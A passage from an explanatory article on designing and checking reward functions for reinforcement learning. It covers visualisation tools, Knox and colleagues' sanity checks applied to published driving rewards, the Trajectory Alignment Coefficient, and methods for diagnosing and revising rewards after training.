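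    assert return_of(slow) > return_of(fast)
```

The original reward fails this test and the revised one passes. The test can run after every edit, and it takes a fraction of a second because no agent has to be trained. It also gives the same result every time because it uses recorded runs. Without it, a designer who later reduces the penalty to fix another problem could easily bring back the old fault, which occurs at any weight below 5 on the squared speed.

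### Tools that work before training

The published tool closest to this design is rlgym-reward-analysis, a Python library that Moschopoulos and colleagues wrote for Rocket League. It has two modules, neither of which needs a trained agent. One draws a reward function's contours over the arena, and the other extracts the reward for each frame from match replay files.

One of their complaints about the existing reward for the ball's distance to the goal was that its plot always looked the same, because the function had no parameters to adjust. Their replacement is:

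R = [exp(−0.5 · d / (c · w_dis))]^(1/w_den)

Here d is the distance and c is a constant that normalises it. The dispersion w_dis is meant to control how far the reward spreads from the goal, and the density w_den how sharply it curves. At d = c, the reward is 0.61 when both are 1. Raising either one to 2 while leaving the other at 1 gives 0.78, and the two settings also give equal rewards at every other distance. Raising an exponential to the power 1/w_den divides its exponent by w_den, so the two parameters have the same effect in the formula as printed. Overlaying the curves for the two settings would show this immediately.

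Moschopoulos and colleagues also tested their reward separately from their new training methods. They trained Necto, an existing bot, on the Lucy-SKG reward, and it beat the standard Necto by 300 to 220 in matches decided by a single goal. The new reward therefore seems to have helped on its own. The plots were only one influence on it, since the researchers also studied game replays and adjusted the weights by trial and error.

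Robotics frameworks now include simpler views, such as mjlab's browser panel, which shows a horizontal bar for each reward term. With the dummy agents, the panel can show an untrained robot's rewards. Each bar is a running mean over about one second, which hides brief events. If the robot acts 50 times a second, a one-step penalty of −10 appears as a bar of −0.2.

### Tools that need a policy or a training run

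In Vizarel, the user loads a saved policy, chooses how many runs to generate and opens the plots. Deshpande and Schneider built the first version so that users could start the system and record data during training by adding two lines of code. A separate thread writes the data to disk to avoid slowing the agent down.

In the later paper, Deshpande and colleagues suggest that seeing states, actions and reward components together could help users design rewards that are immune to reward hacking, but they did not test this. In their walkthrough, they examine HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and find large swings in the error of the agent's return estimates. They suspect that the learning algorithm overestimates returns, and they recommend a different one. That would be a fault in the learning algorithm. A fault in the reward would be harder to see, because a saved policy only visits the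 states it has learned to visit.

RLInspect is less directly tied to the reward formula. It collects data from a training run, sends it to separate modules for states, actions, rewards and the neural network, and puts all the plots into one HTML file. The reward module shows averages, the standard deviation (which it calls volatility), and the standard deviation divided by the mean (a "risk-reward ratio"). Kalra and colleagues demonstrate it on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The reward became more volatile around episodes 650 to 670, at about the time the signals used to update the network almost vanished.

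These statistics help to diagnose unstable training, but they have two weaknesses for reward design. The module removes outliers before computing them, and an outlier may be the fault a designer needs to find, such as a reward of −39.5 for a nearly upright pole. The ratio also stops being meaningful when rewards are negative or average close to zero. For example, it could never be positive with the gridworld's aligned reward of −1 per step.

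Newer tools mostly watch training as it happens:

- rscope displays runs during training with one algorithm, PPO. It plots only the first 14 metrics and doesn't pick out the shaping rewards, so a reward with many components may be partly invisible.
- Isaac Lab's *Visualization* describes four viewers for NVIDIA's robot simulator. Only one of them draws live plots. Another records runs and lets the user move back and forth through them.
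- rlmcp, a package from 2026, shows reward bars and plots of each term in a browser while the robot trains. It found 73 adjustable settings in an Isaac Lab task by reading the task's configuration, which is possible only because the framework keeps its terms separate.

The tool in *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from behaviour instead of a formula. One view arranges all the sampled behaviours on a map, and the other shows selected ones in detail, with plots over time. The user explores groups of behaviours to find better weights for the reward components. In simulated tests, the system reached the best weights with fewer queries than methods that show two behaviours at a time.

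| Tool | Input | Main views | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlgym-reward-analysis | Reward function or match replays | Contours over the arena, reward per frame | Before training |
| mjlab viewer | Environment and a dummy or trained agent | Robot, bar for each reward term | Before training |
| MineRL viewer | Recorded runs | Observation, action, reward | Before training |
| Interactive Reward Tuning | Sampled behaviours | Map of behaviours, details over time | Once there are behaviours to compare |
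| rscope and rlmcp | Training in progress | Robot, metrics or reward terms | During training |
| RLInspect | Data from training | Reward statistics, explored states, network | During training |
| Vizarel | Saved policy and its runs | Linked states, actions and reward components | After some training |

### What user studies have measured

In the most relevant study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards. In a third condition, participants saw both the alignment score and a plot comparing the expert's ranking of the runs with the ranking under each reward. Every participant worked under all three conditions.

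| | Reward only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Average time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The plot added almost nothing to the success rate, although 93% left little room for improvement. Still, 73% of the participants liked the version with the plot best. One said that it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". No participant saw the plot without the score, so the study can't show the effect of the plot alone. The times also exclude the work of ranking the runs beforehand.

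Other studies test tools that help people compare behaviours, so that software can learn a reward from the comparisons. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had 42 people each compare 105 pairs of runs by a robot that picks up and places objects. Those whose interface pointed out features of the runs noticed more relevant details and labelled more consistently than those with a conventional interface. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let users judge groups of behaviours instead of pairs. According to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's summary, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, simulated skeletons trained this way performed up to 60% better, though the study had few test subjects.

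None of these studies measures whether plotting a reward against state variables prevents bad rewards. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Booth and colleagues' experiment, giving half of the designers a visualisation tool and counting the valid rewards in each group. Heat maps would probably make little difference in that task, since the reward is four numbers that the designers can already see. Showing the running return is more likely to help, because it adds up the rewards, which participant 25 neglected to do.

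## Which checks can a reward be put through before training?

A tool that adds up rewards is useful only if the designer knows which runs to compare. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks to help with this and tried them on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find on the subject from a top robotics or machine learning venue. They worked out the full reward function for ten of these, mostly by writing to the researchers.

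| Check | What the designer looks for | Needs a trained policy? | Failure is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Components that reward a method instead of an outcome | No | Fault |
| 2. Preference order | A worse run with a higher return than a better one | No | Fault |
| 3. Indifference point | A gamble that people would refuse but that beats the safe option | No | Fault |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the trained agent's return | Yes | Fault |
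| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no component measures | No | Fault |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two components that measure the same outcome | No | Warning |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes made only to improve one agent's performance | No, but it concerns earlier training runs | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, end condition or step length | No | Warning |

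Knox and colleagues classed missing attributes as a warning in their 2021 preprint and as a fault in the published 2023 version. The earlier classification has some merit, because some omissions are harmless, as with the cleaning robot whose reward left out the kitchen. Checks 4 and 7 depend on what happens in training, so they are for revising a reward after a training run. A designer can run the other six with pen and paper.

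### Components that reward a method

In the first check, the designer decides whether each component of the reward measures an outcome or a way of achieving one. One test is whether anybody would care about the component if it affected nothing else. People care about collisions for their own sake, but not about the angle of the steering wheel. A component that measures a way of achieving an outcome is shaping, and it passes only if the designer uses a method known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, or has a persuasive argument that it does no harm.

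Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars to steer straight, pass other vehicles, stay in the centre of the lane or keep the turn signal off. Two more papers were debatable cases. One rewarded the car for keeping to the right, which is legally required in some US states and only a habit in others.

Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one, about a racing game, mentioned a harmful effect: the cars did not take the best path, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

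Two hints can also combine into an unintended third hint. One reward in the survey gives 0.5 for overtaking and −0.25 for each change of lane. A car that pulls out and overtakes gains 0.25, but moving back in reduces its total to zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple theoretical example in which confusing means with ends even slightly leads to a policy that does badly on the true reward.

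Knox recommends first writing an aligned reward without shaping, then adding any shaping that is needed as a separate function. The designer can then plot the true return and the shaped return side by side during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

### A crash or a parked car

People find it hard to give a run a score but often easy to say which of two runs is better. The second check uses this. If everybody agrees that run A is worse than run B, the return of A must be lower:

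A ≺ B ⇔ G(A) < G(B)

Here ≺ means "is less preferred than" and G is the return. A single pair that breaks the rule proves the reward is faulty but doesn't show how badly. Knox calls this check the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment.

In one example, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 if it crashes. If it makes four steps of progress and then crashes, its return is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so the reward ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked.

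A fixed penalty has to exceed all the reward that the car can collect before it crashes. Raising the penalty to 5 is enough on the original route, where the crash now returns −1, but not on a longer route where the car can make six steps of progress first and the crash returns 1. The designer should therefore test the longest route on which the reward will be used.

Knox and colleagues compared the undiscounted return of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, collisions appear to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows the estimated returns for six of them.

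| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −516, which leaves out the effect of the car's speed on the penalty. The figure in the table follows the paper's formula, and it is the one that fits the paper's later results.)

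The three-component intersection reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 passes the check, as does the reward for driving through a crowd. On the roundabout, the car earns almost 5 for every tenth of a second at the best speed, while a crash subtracts 10 and leaving the lane subtracts 1, so less than a quarter of a second of driving offsets a collision. In the first town-driving task, the car earns 1 per metre and a crash subtracts about 2.

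Knox and colleagues had to guess some details, such as a one-kilometre route when a paper gave no length, but the gaps in the failing rows are far too large for these guesses to matter. They also say that nobody should judge the racing game by the safety standards of real roads.

Arriving has the highest return in every row, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash under any of these rewards. The faulty order matters for imperfect drivers, which include every agent during training and most agents after it. On the roundabout, a policy that crashes on every trip scores far better than one that never drives, so a designer watching the return rise would think the agent was improving.

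### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can put a crash below a parked car and still accept too many crashes. In the example of a car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, a 90% chance of arriving beat staying parked. The third check finds the exact probability at which this changes, called the indifference point. Let p be the probability of arriving, so that 1 − p is the probability of a crash. At the indifference point, the gamble and the safe option have the same expected return:

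G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

With the returns above, p = (0 + 50)/(10 + 50) = 5/6. Under this reward, any policy that arrives on more than five trips in six is better than not driving.

A distance is easier to judge than a probability. At p = 5/6 there are five successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash ends halfway, so the car drives 5.5 trip lengths per collision. If a trip is ten kilometres long, that is one collision every 55 kilometres.

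Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the previous check. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and a trip is 40 metres long, which gives 1.02 kilometres per collision. For the intersection, p is 0.835 and a trip is about 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 kilometres per collision.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often, roughly once every 75,000 kilometres when sober. Multiplying their risk by 37 to account for drunkenness, Knox and colleagues estimated roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk driver of that age. The strictest, the one for the crowd, would approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that drunk driver.

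The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are, because crowds and intersections are more dangerous than an average stretch of road and police reports miss many minor collisions. Knox and colleagues call the human figures very rough bounds on the risk that US society accepts. But a factor of 2,000 is too large for such errors to explain.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse to choose a penalty. The number of successful trips needed to make up for one crash is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a trip, both measured relative to staying parked. In the example, this is 50/10 = 5. If the designer requires 75,000 kilometres per collision and each trip is ten kilometres, one crash has to cancel the gain from about 7,500 trips, so its return should be about −75,000 instead of −50.

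The method also works outside driving. It needs a safe option that the agent can always choose, and a gamble that can turn out better or worse than the safe option. Knox and colleagues suggest a video game in which the player can finish a level at once or stay to collect more points and risk running out of time.

### Do heavy penalties stop an agent from learning?

With a crash penalty of −75,000, the agent may never learn to drive. A beginner crashes on far more than one trip in 7,500, so parking is better for it than driving, but if it parks it gets no practice. The lenient penalties in the published rewards may have been meant to avoid this problem.

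Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping openly and carefully. They also argue against leniency because the right amount depends on how good the agent is. With a penalty of 50, an agent that crashes on half of its trips expects −20 per trip and should park. An agent that crashes on a tenth of its trips expects 4 and should drive, but the penalty now gives it too little incentive to become safer. The penalty would have to keep growing as the agent improved, but the task's definition should not depend on the agent's skill.

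Knox and colleagues propose putting the full penalty in the true reward and reducing it at first with a temporary shaping term. The term shrinks as the agent improves, until only the true reward is left. This answers the objection in principle, but they did not train any agents this way. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks.

### What the algorithm does to the reward

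An algorithm may change the reward before learning from it. Some implementations clip rewards, which limits every value to a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the collision counts as −1, and the indifference point drops from 0.999999 to 0.5. The agent then learns to accept a crash on almost half of its trips, even though the reward as written still penalizes a collision by 1,000,000.

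Discounting is a more common problem. Knox suggests calculating how long it takes for a reward to shrink to 10% and to 1% of its value:

time to 10% = step length × log(0.1) / log(γ)

The table gives the results for steps of a tenth of a second, which are common in driving.

| γ | Time to 10% | Time to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

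Even at γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1,000 that is a minute away counts for only −2.4.

One surveyed paper, on the town-driving task with a reward for speed, used γ = 0.9, which can make hitting a pedestrian score better than swerving. At 60 kilometres per hour the car receives a reward of 60 per step. Hitting a pedestrian gives a penalty of 100 and ends the run, and each step in the opposite lane also gives a penalty of 100. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian by driving in the opposite lane for 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps. With γ = 0.9, its discounted future reward for speed totals 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, and the 15 penalties total about −794. Swerving therefore returns about −194, which is worse than the −100 for hitting the pedestrian. With γ = 0.99 and a long road ahead, swerving returns about 4,600.

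Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the algorithm's. He recommends not discounting tasks that end, because people don't judge outcomes that way and discounting makes returns harder to read. The algorithm can still use a discount factor to make learning more stable. A designer can run the comparisons with the task's factor to check whether the reward describes the right task, then again with the algorithm's factor to see what the agent will try to maximise.

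### Scoring many comparisons at once

With more than a few runs, a designer needs a summary of how many pairs the reward puts in the right order. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this in 2025. A person who knows the task compares pairs of runs, the designer computes the returns of the same runs, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

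σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person prefers one. Y is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considers equally good. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and it ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

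The example returns to the car and adds a fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would rank arriving first, then staying parked, then the gamble, then a certain crash. The original reward gives the gamble an expected return of 4, which places it above staying parked. One of the six pairs is therefore in the wrong order, and σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The table also shows the effect of a heavier crash penalty.

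| Return of a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Right | Wrong | Tied | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward can get a perfect score because the list leaves out options it would rank wrongly. With a crash at −100, a gamble with an 8% chance of crashing has an expected return of 1.2, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A designer who cares about risks of one in 10,000 has to include gambles with similar odds in the list. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers the score no more than swapping two nearly equal trips.

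In a 2024 workshop paper, Knox and James MacGlashan had already described ways to detect misalignment, but according to Muslimani and colleagues these only show whether a reward is misaligned. A score shows whether an edit to the reward has helped. Unlike the distances between rewards, the coefficient doesn't require a true reward for comparison. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

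In the first user study, practitioners chose the better of two rewards far more often when they saw the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues decided which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and a range of settings, so the result did not depend on one algorithm. But the "expert" ranking came from the task metric. Real experts make mistakes and contradict themselves, and the coefficient can't be more reliable than their preferences.

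The 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues was a harder test, because the practitioners had to set eight weights themselves. A member of the research team compared 148 pairs of clips, and the practitioners were shown 15 of these. Those who saw the coefficient wrote significantly better rewards than the others (p = 0.042, one-sided test), but only 11 people took part. Agents trained on those better rewards still landed on the pad only 63% of the time, compared with 100% for the hand-written reference reward distributed with the environment.

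Even with the coefficient, the participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore looked for a way to let a computer do the tuning. A count of correct pairs changes in jumps, so an algorithm that improves weights in small steps can't use it. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, changes smoothly:

E[y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first run and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. E is the average over all pairs.

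On Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned this way landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences. That difference could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, where Muslimani and colleagues learned a reward for fast driving from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. The resulting agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the usual method and 276 for the standard reward.

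When a reward gets a pair badly wrong, the usual method keeps adjusting the weights to correct it. Soft-TAC hardly adjusts them for such a pair, so a few mistaken or impossible labels can't spoil the result. In Gran Turismo 7, this let the weight on progress rise to 7.0, while the usual method stopped at 0.5. But a badly misjudged pair could be the only crash in the data rather than a labelling mistake, so a designer should look at such pairs before letting an algorithm ignore them.

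### Outcomes left out or counted twice

Comparing runs can expose a missing outcome only if the runs differ in that outcome. For the fifth check, the designer therefore lists everything that matters about a run, preferably before looking at the formula, and marks which component measures each item. Knox and colleagues checked the ten rewards against their list of eight outcomes for driving, and every reward lacked at least one. The rewards most often covered time, collisions and progress.

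The marks depend partly on judgement. For example, one reward penalised acceleration and the time taken, and a designer could argue that together these roughly cover fuel use. Acceleration also affects passengers' comfort, but penalising it doesn't cover sudden jerks or the fright caused by late braking.

The sixth check uses the same list to find outcomes with two marks. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, a dented bumper counts twice. Both penalties are still needed, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs part. If the overlap remains, it can give too much weight to one part of good driving, and it makes the combined effect of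 the components harder to understand.

For each outcome on the list, Knox advises finding a per-step reward that adds up to the outcome's value over the whole run, as −1 per step does for time. Writing every component in the same unit also makes mistaken comparisons easier to spot. Without a shared unit, it is hard to say whether −31 is a sensible return for driving through a crowd.

### Describing the whole problem

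Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length. Knox and colleagues conjecture that a gap in the description may mean the researchers had not thought about the problem enough.

The step length affects how long a car must drive to make up for a crash. In one task, the car earned up to 1 per step for speed and lost 10 for a crash, so ten steps at top speed offset the crash penalty. Each step was one frame of the simulation, but the lead researcher did not know how long a frame was in simulated time. Those ten steps would take one second if a frame was a tenth of a second, or ten seconds if it was a whole second.

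*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much broader description for systems that people use. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and learning algorithm, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes writing these reports before deployment, so that the people affected can discuss the objective while it is still easy to change.

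Gilbert and colleagues want designers to keep updating the report afterwards. They contrast it with a model card, a short document that describes a trained model's properties at one point in time. A system can change its surroundings so that its original objective no longer suits them. One of their examples is Los Gatos, California, where routing software sent drivers along a shortcut that could not carry the traffic. They wrote sample reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

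A Reward Report would have exposed the reward that ranks a crash above a parked car only if somebody had also computed the returns. It is more useful for questions that arithmetic can't answer, such as whose interests the weights should reflect.

### A combined checklist

The list below starts with the checks that take the least effort and leaves out the two that depend on training. Step 5, plotting the reward against state variables, comes from the tool for Rocket League by Moschopoulos and colleagues, because none of the eight checks by Knox and colleagues involves such a plot. The plot in Knox's slides compares the true return with the shaped return.

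1. Write down the reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length (Knox and colleagues, check 8).
2. List the outcomes that matter and mark which component measures each. Look for outcomes with no mark or with two (checks 5 and 6).
3. Move every component that rewards a method into a separate shaping function. Make it potential-based, write down why it is safe, or remove it (check 1).
4. Find out whether the algorithm clips rewards, and calculate the time to 10% and 1% of a reward's value (Knox).
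5. Plot each component against the state variables it uses (Moschopoulos and colleagues).
6. Compute the returns of a success, the worst failure and doing nothing, on the longest route or run. Add a run that stays wherever the reward per step is positive. Check that the order is right (check 2).
7. Calculate the indifference point and convert it into a failure rate that people can judge. If it is too lenient, work out the penalty from the rate they would accept (check 3).
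8. Have somebody who knows the task rank about a dozen varied runs, including gambles with realistic odds. Compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and look at every pair in the wrong order (Muslimani and colleagues).
9. Record the reasons for the final choice and the evidence that would change it (Gilbert and colleagues).

A change at any step can undo an earlier one, so the designer should repeat steps 4 to 8 after each edit. For example, a heavier crash penalty from step 7 is useless if the algorithm clips it.

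There is good evidence that the checks find faults, since most of the published driving rewards failed the first three. There is much less evidence that they lead to better agents. Knox and colleagues did not train agents on corrected rewards, and Knox says in his slides that reward design has no best practices yet and lists validated ones as a goal for future research. The improvement on Lunar Lander is direct evidence, but only for step 8 and in one simulated task.

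## How should a reward be revised after a training run?

An agent can behave badly even if its reward passed every check before training. The reward may be flawed, or it may be sound and the algorithm may have failed to maximise it. The designer should find out which happened before changing either.

### The reward or the algorithm

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a test for this, the Optimization Verification test. Ng introduces it with speech recognition, where a program scores possible transcriptions and searches for the one with the highest score. If the program outputs the wrong sentence, either the search missed the right one or the wrong one scored higher. Comparing the two sentences' scores shows which happened.

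His example from reinforcement learning is a helicopter that has to land with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise. Suppose the trained agent's landings are bumpier than a human pilot's and look less safe. The designer computes the return G of a landing by each:

- If G(human) > G(agent), the reward ranks the better landing higher and the algorithm failed to find it. The designer should work on the algorithm.
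- If G(human) ≤ G(agent), the reward fails to rank the better landing higher. The designer should work on the reward.

The human landing only has to be better than the agent's, so a scripted run can replace it in tasks that people can't do. Ng also advises testing many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If the score causes 95% of them, even a perfect search would remove only about 5%.

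Suppose a warehouse robot has to put five parcels on a shelf. It earns 2 each time it puts a parcel there and loses 0.1 per step, and the run ends when all five are on the shelf. A human operator steers the robot to finish in 50 steps, for a return of 10 − 5 = 5. The trained agent takes 78 steps. It takes a parcel down and puts it back three times, which uses 18 steps, and it spends another 10 on a detour along an empty aisle. Its return is 16 − 7.8 = 8.2, which is higher than the operator's, so the reward is at fault.

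The opposite result, in which the human run scores higher, is less conclusive because it shows only that the reward ranks this one pair of runs correctly. Suppose that earlier in training the agent spent 6 steps taking a parcel down once and wasted 30 more wandering about. Its return was 12 − 8.6 = 3.4, less than the operator's 5, so the test would have suggested that the algorithm was at fault. But a better algorithm would only have exploited the faulty reward sooner.

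The designer should also compute the returns twice, with and without the discounting and clipping that the algorithm applies. In the town-driving example, swerving around a pedestrian had a higher return than hitting one at γ = 0.99, but a lower return at γ = 0.9. If the good run has the higher return only at the higher γ, the designer should change the discount factor, because editing the reward would hide the cause.

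Scripted runs can also show whether strange behaviour comes from the reward or from training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that simulated humanoids earned high scores from a benchmark's reference rewards for walking and crawling, though their movements looked nothing like a person's. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similar scores, so the fault was in the reference rewards.

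### True return and shaped return

Ng's test compares finished runs. To see how the agent reached its result, the designer can plot the true return beside the shaped return, as Knox recommends. Knox presents this plot in his slides as a debugging aid but doesn't interpret each combination of curves. The interpretations below follow from what the two returns measure.

| Shaped return | True return | Likely meaning | Next step |
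|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning the task | Keep training and watch for the curves to separate |
| Rises | Flat | The agent follows the hints but has not achieved the outcome | Watch some runs to see whether it is getting closer |
| Rises | Falls | The hints conflict with the task | Correct or remove the shaping |
| Falls | Rises | The hints discourage good behaviour, or the designer is phasing out a bonus | Check the sign and size of the shaping |
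| Falls | Falls | Training is unstable | Work on the algorithm |
| Flat | Flat | The agent has learned nothing, or has finished learning | Compare its runs with a good one, as in Ng's test |

If the true reward was for reaching the goal, the bicycle that circled its starting point would have produced the second row. More training would not have helped, and anyone who watched a few rides would have seen why.

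Potential-based shaping makes the plot easier to check, because the two curves should stay the same distance apart if all runs start in the same state. If the gap changes, the code probably has a mistake, such as a final potential that isn't zero. The designer may also have plotted the returns without the discount factor that the shaping uses.

Few designers have these curves. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported the return. Most compared policies on other measures, such as collisions. Without the return, a reader can't tell how many collisions were due to the reward and how many to imperfect learning.

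### Editing out the bad behaviour

When a trained agent does something undesirable during a run, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the run's return, changing the run as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and estimating the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Their check on preference order makes the same comparison, but this one uses behaviour the designer may never have imagined.

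The table shows the test applied to the warehouse robot. The last column shows a revised reward, which also subtracts 2 whenever the robot takes a parcel off the shelf.

| Run | Steps | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 78 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Without the repeated shelving | 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Without the detour | 68 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Without either | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

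Under the original reward, removing the repeated shelving lowers the return from 8.2 to 4.0, so the reward encourages repeated shelving. Removing the detour raises the return to 9.2, so the reward already discourages detours, and more training may be enough to get rid of them. Under the revised reward, both edits raise the return.

The table also shows why the edit should be small. A designer who removed both behaviours at once would see the return fall from 8.2 to 5.0 and might add a pointless penalty for empty aisles.

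This test also detects the loophole that Ng's test missed in the earlier run. The one repetition in that run raised its return from 10 − 8 = 2 to 3.4.

Long tasks may need a diagnosis for each stage. *RDA* (2026), a system that automates reward revision, splits a task into subtasks and looks for failures in each. In its example, a humanoid robot trained with a hand-written reward reaches a box but doesn't complete the rest of the delivery.

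Somebody still has to notice the bad behaviour, and Knox and colleagues warn that a subtle loophole can limit an agent's performance without dominating its behaviour. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. That would count in favour of trial and error, which they otherwise criticise.

### Which changes are legitimate?

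Knox and colleagues accept changes that make the reward measure outcomes better, including changes a designer makes after seeing some behaviour and realising they want something different. They also accept tuning a separate shaping term. They reject changes to the true reward that are meant only to help an agent perform better. The table applies their rule to the warehouse robot.

| Change | Reason | Acceptable? |
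|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 when a parcel leaves the shelf | The reward counted placements instead of parcels on the shelf | Yes |
| Penalise labels that face the wall | The designer saw such parcels and realised that staff need to read the labels | Yes |
| Increase a separate shaping bonus for approaching the shelf | The robot learns too slowly | Yes |
| Halve the true penalty for dropping a parcel | The robot refuses to pick up heavy parcels | No |

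They object in principle because the reward defines the problem, and nobody should change a problem to suit one candidate solution. In practice, they worry about overfitting. They also suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than they did during trial and error, which would leave its effects over a full training run unknown.

Practitioners can reply that a reward is useless if no agent can learn from it, however well it describes the task. The experiment by Singh and colleagues supports them, since its agent did best with a reward that differed from the task metric. Suppose a robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A human operator scores 1 and the untrained agent scores 0, so by Ng's test the fault lies in the algorithm, but a denser reward may be the quickest fix.

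Much of the disagreement disappears if the designer puts the hints in a separate function. Knox and colleagues regard shaping as part of the solution, so they see adding a hint as a way to improve the algorithm. For the robot that refuses heavy parcels, the designer can use a temporary shaping term, as they propose for crash penalties.

Hints can still cause bad behavior when they are separate from the true reward. A badly designed bonus for approaching the shelf can make the robot walk back and forth either way, but separating it lets the designer see the problem in the true return.

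How to settle the remaining disagreement depends on what the designer will do with the reward. A team that trains one robot with one algorithm and deploys the finished policy loses little by tuning the reward to that algorithm, provided the team judges the robot by the task metric. The stricter rule makes more sense for researchers who publish a reward as a benchmark and for anyone who expects to retrain with a larger network or a new simulator. Most projects that last more than a few months will probably have to retrain.

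### Safeguards

A single training run is weak evidence that a change to the reward helped, because the result depends partly on the random seed, the number that determines the agent's initial settings and its random choices. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good rewards and trains one agent on each. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by luck. Averaging five seeds per reward reduces this gap to about 0.7 of those standard deviations. The designer should still retrain with the winning reward on new seeds, since its first score is probably too high.

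The designer should also set some environments aside during tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this for automated methods of writing rewards. The researchers tried 24 configurations of one method on four robot-arm tasks, then compared the result with existing methods on 21 tasks. It came out ahead, but its lead could have come from the tasks they had tuned it on, so they ranked the methods again without those four tasks, and then without all seven used at any point in development. The ranking held both times. When they tested 30 individual design choices across nine tasks, only four clearly helped, so a change that works on one task may well not work on another.

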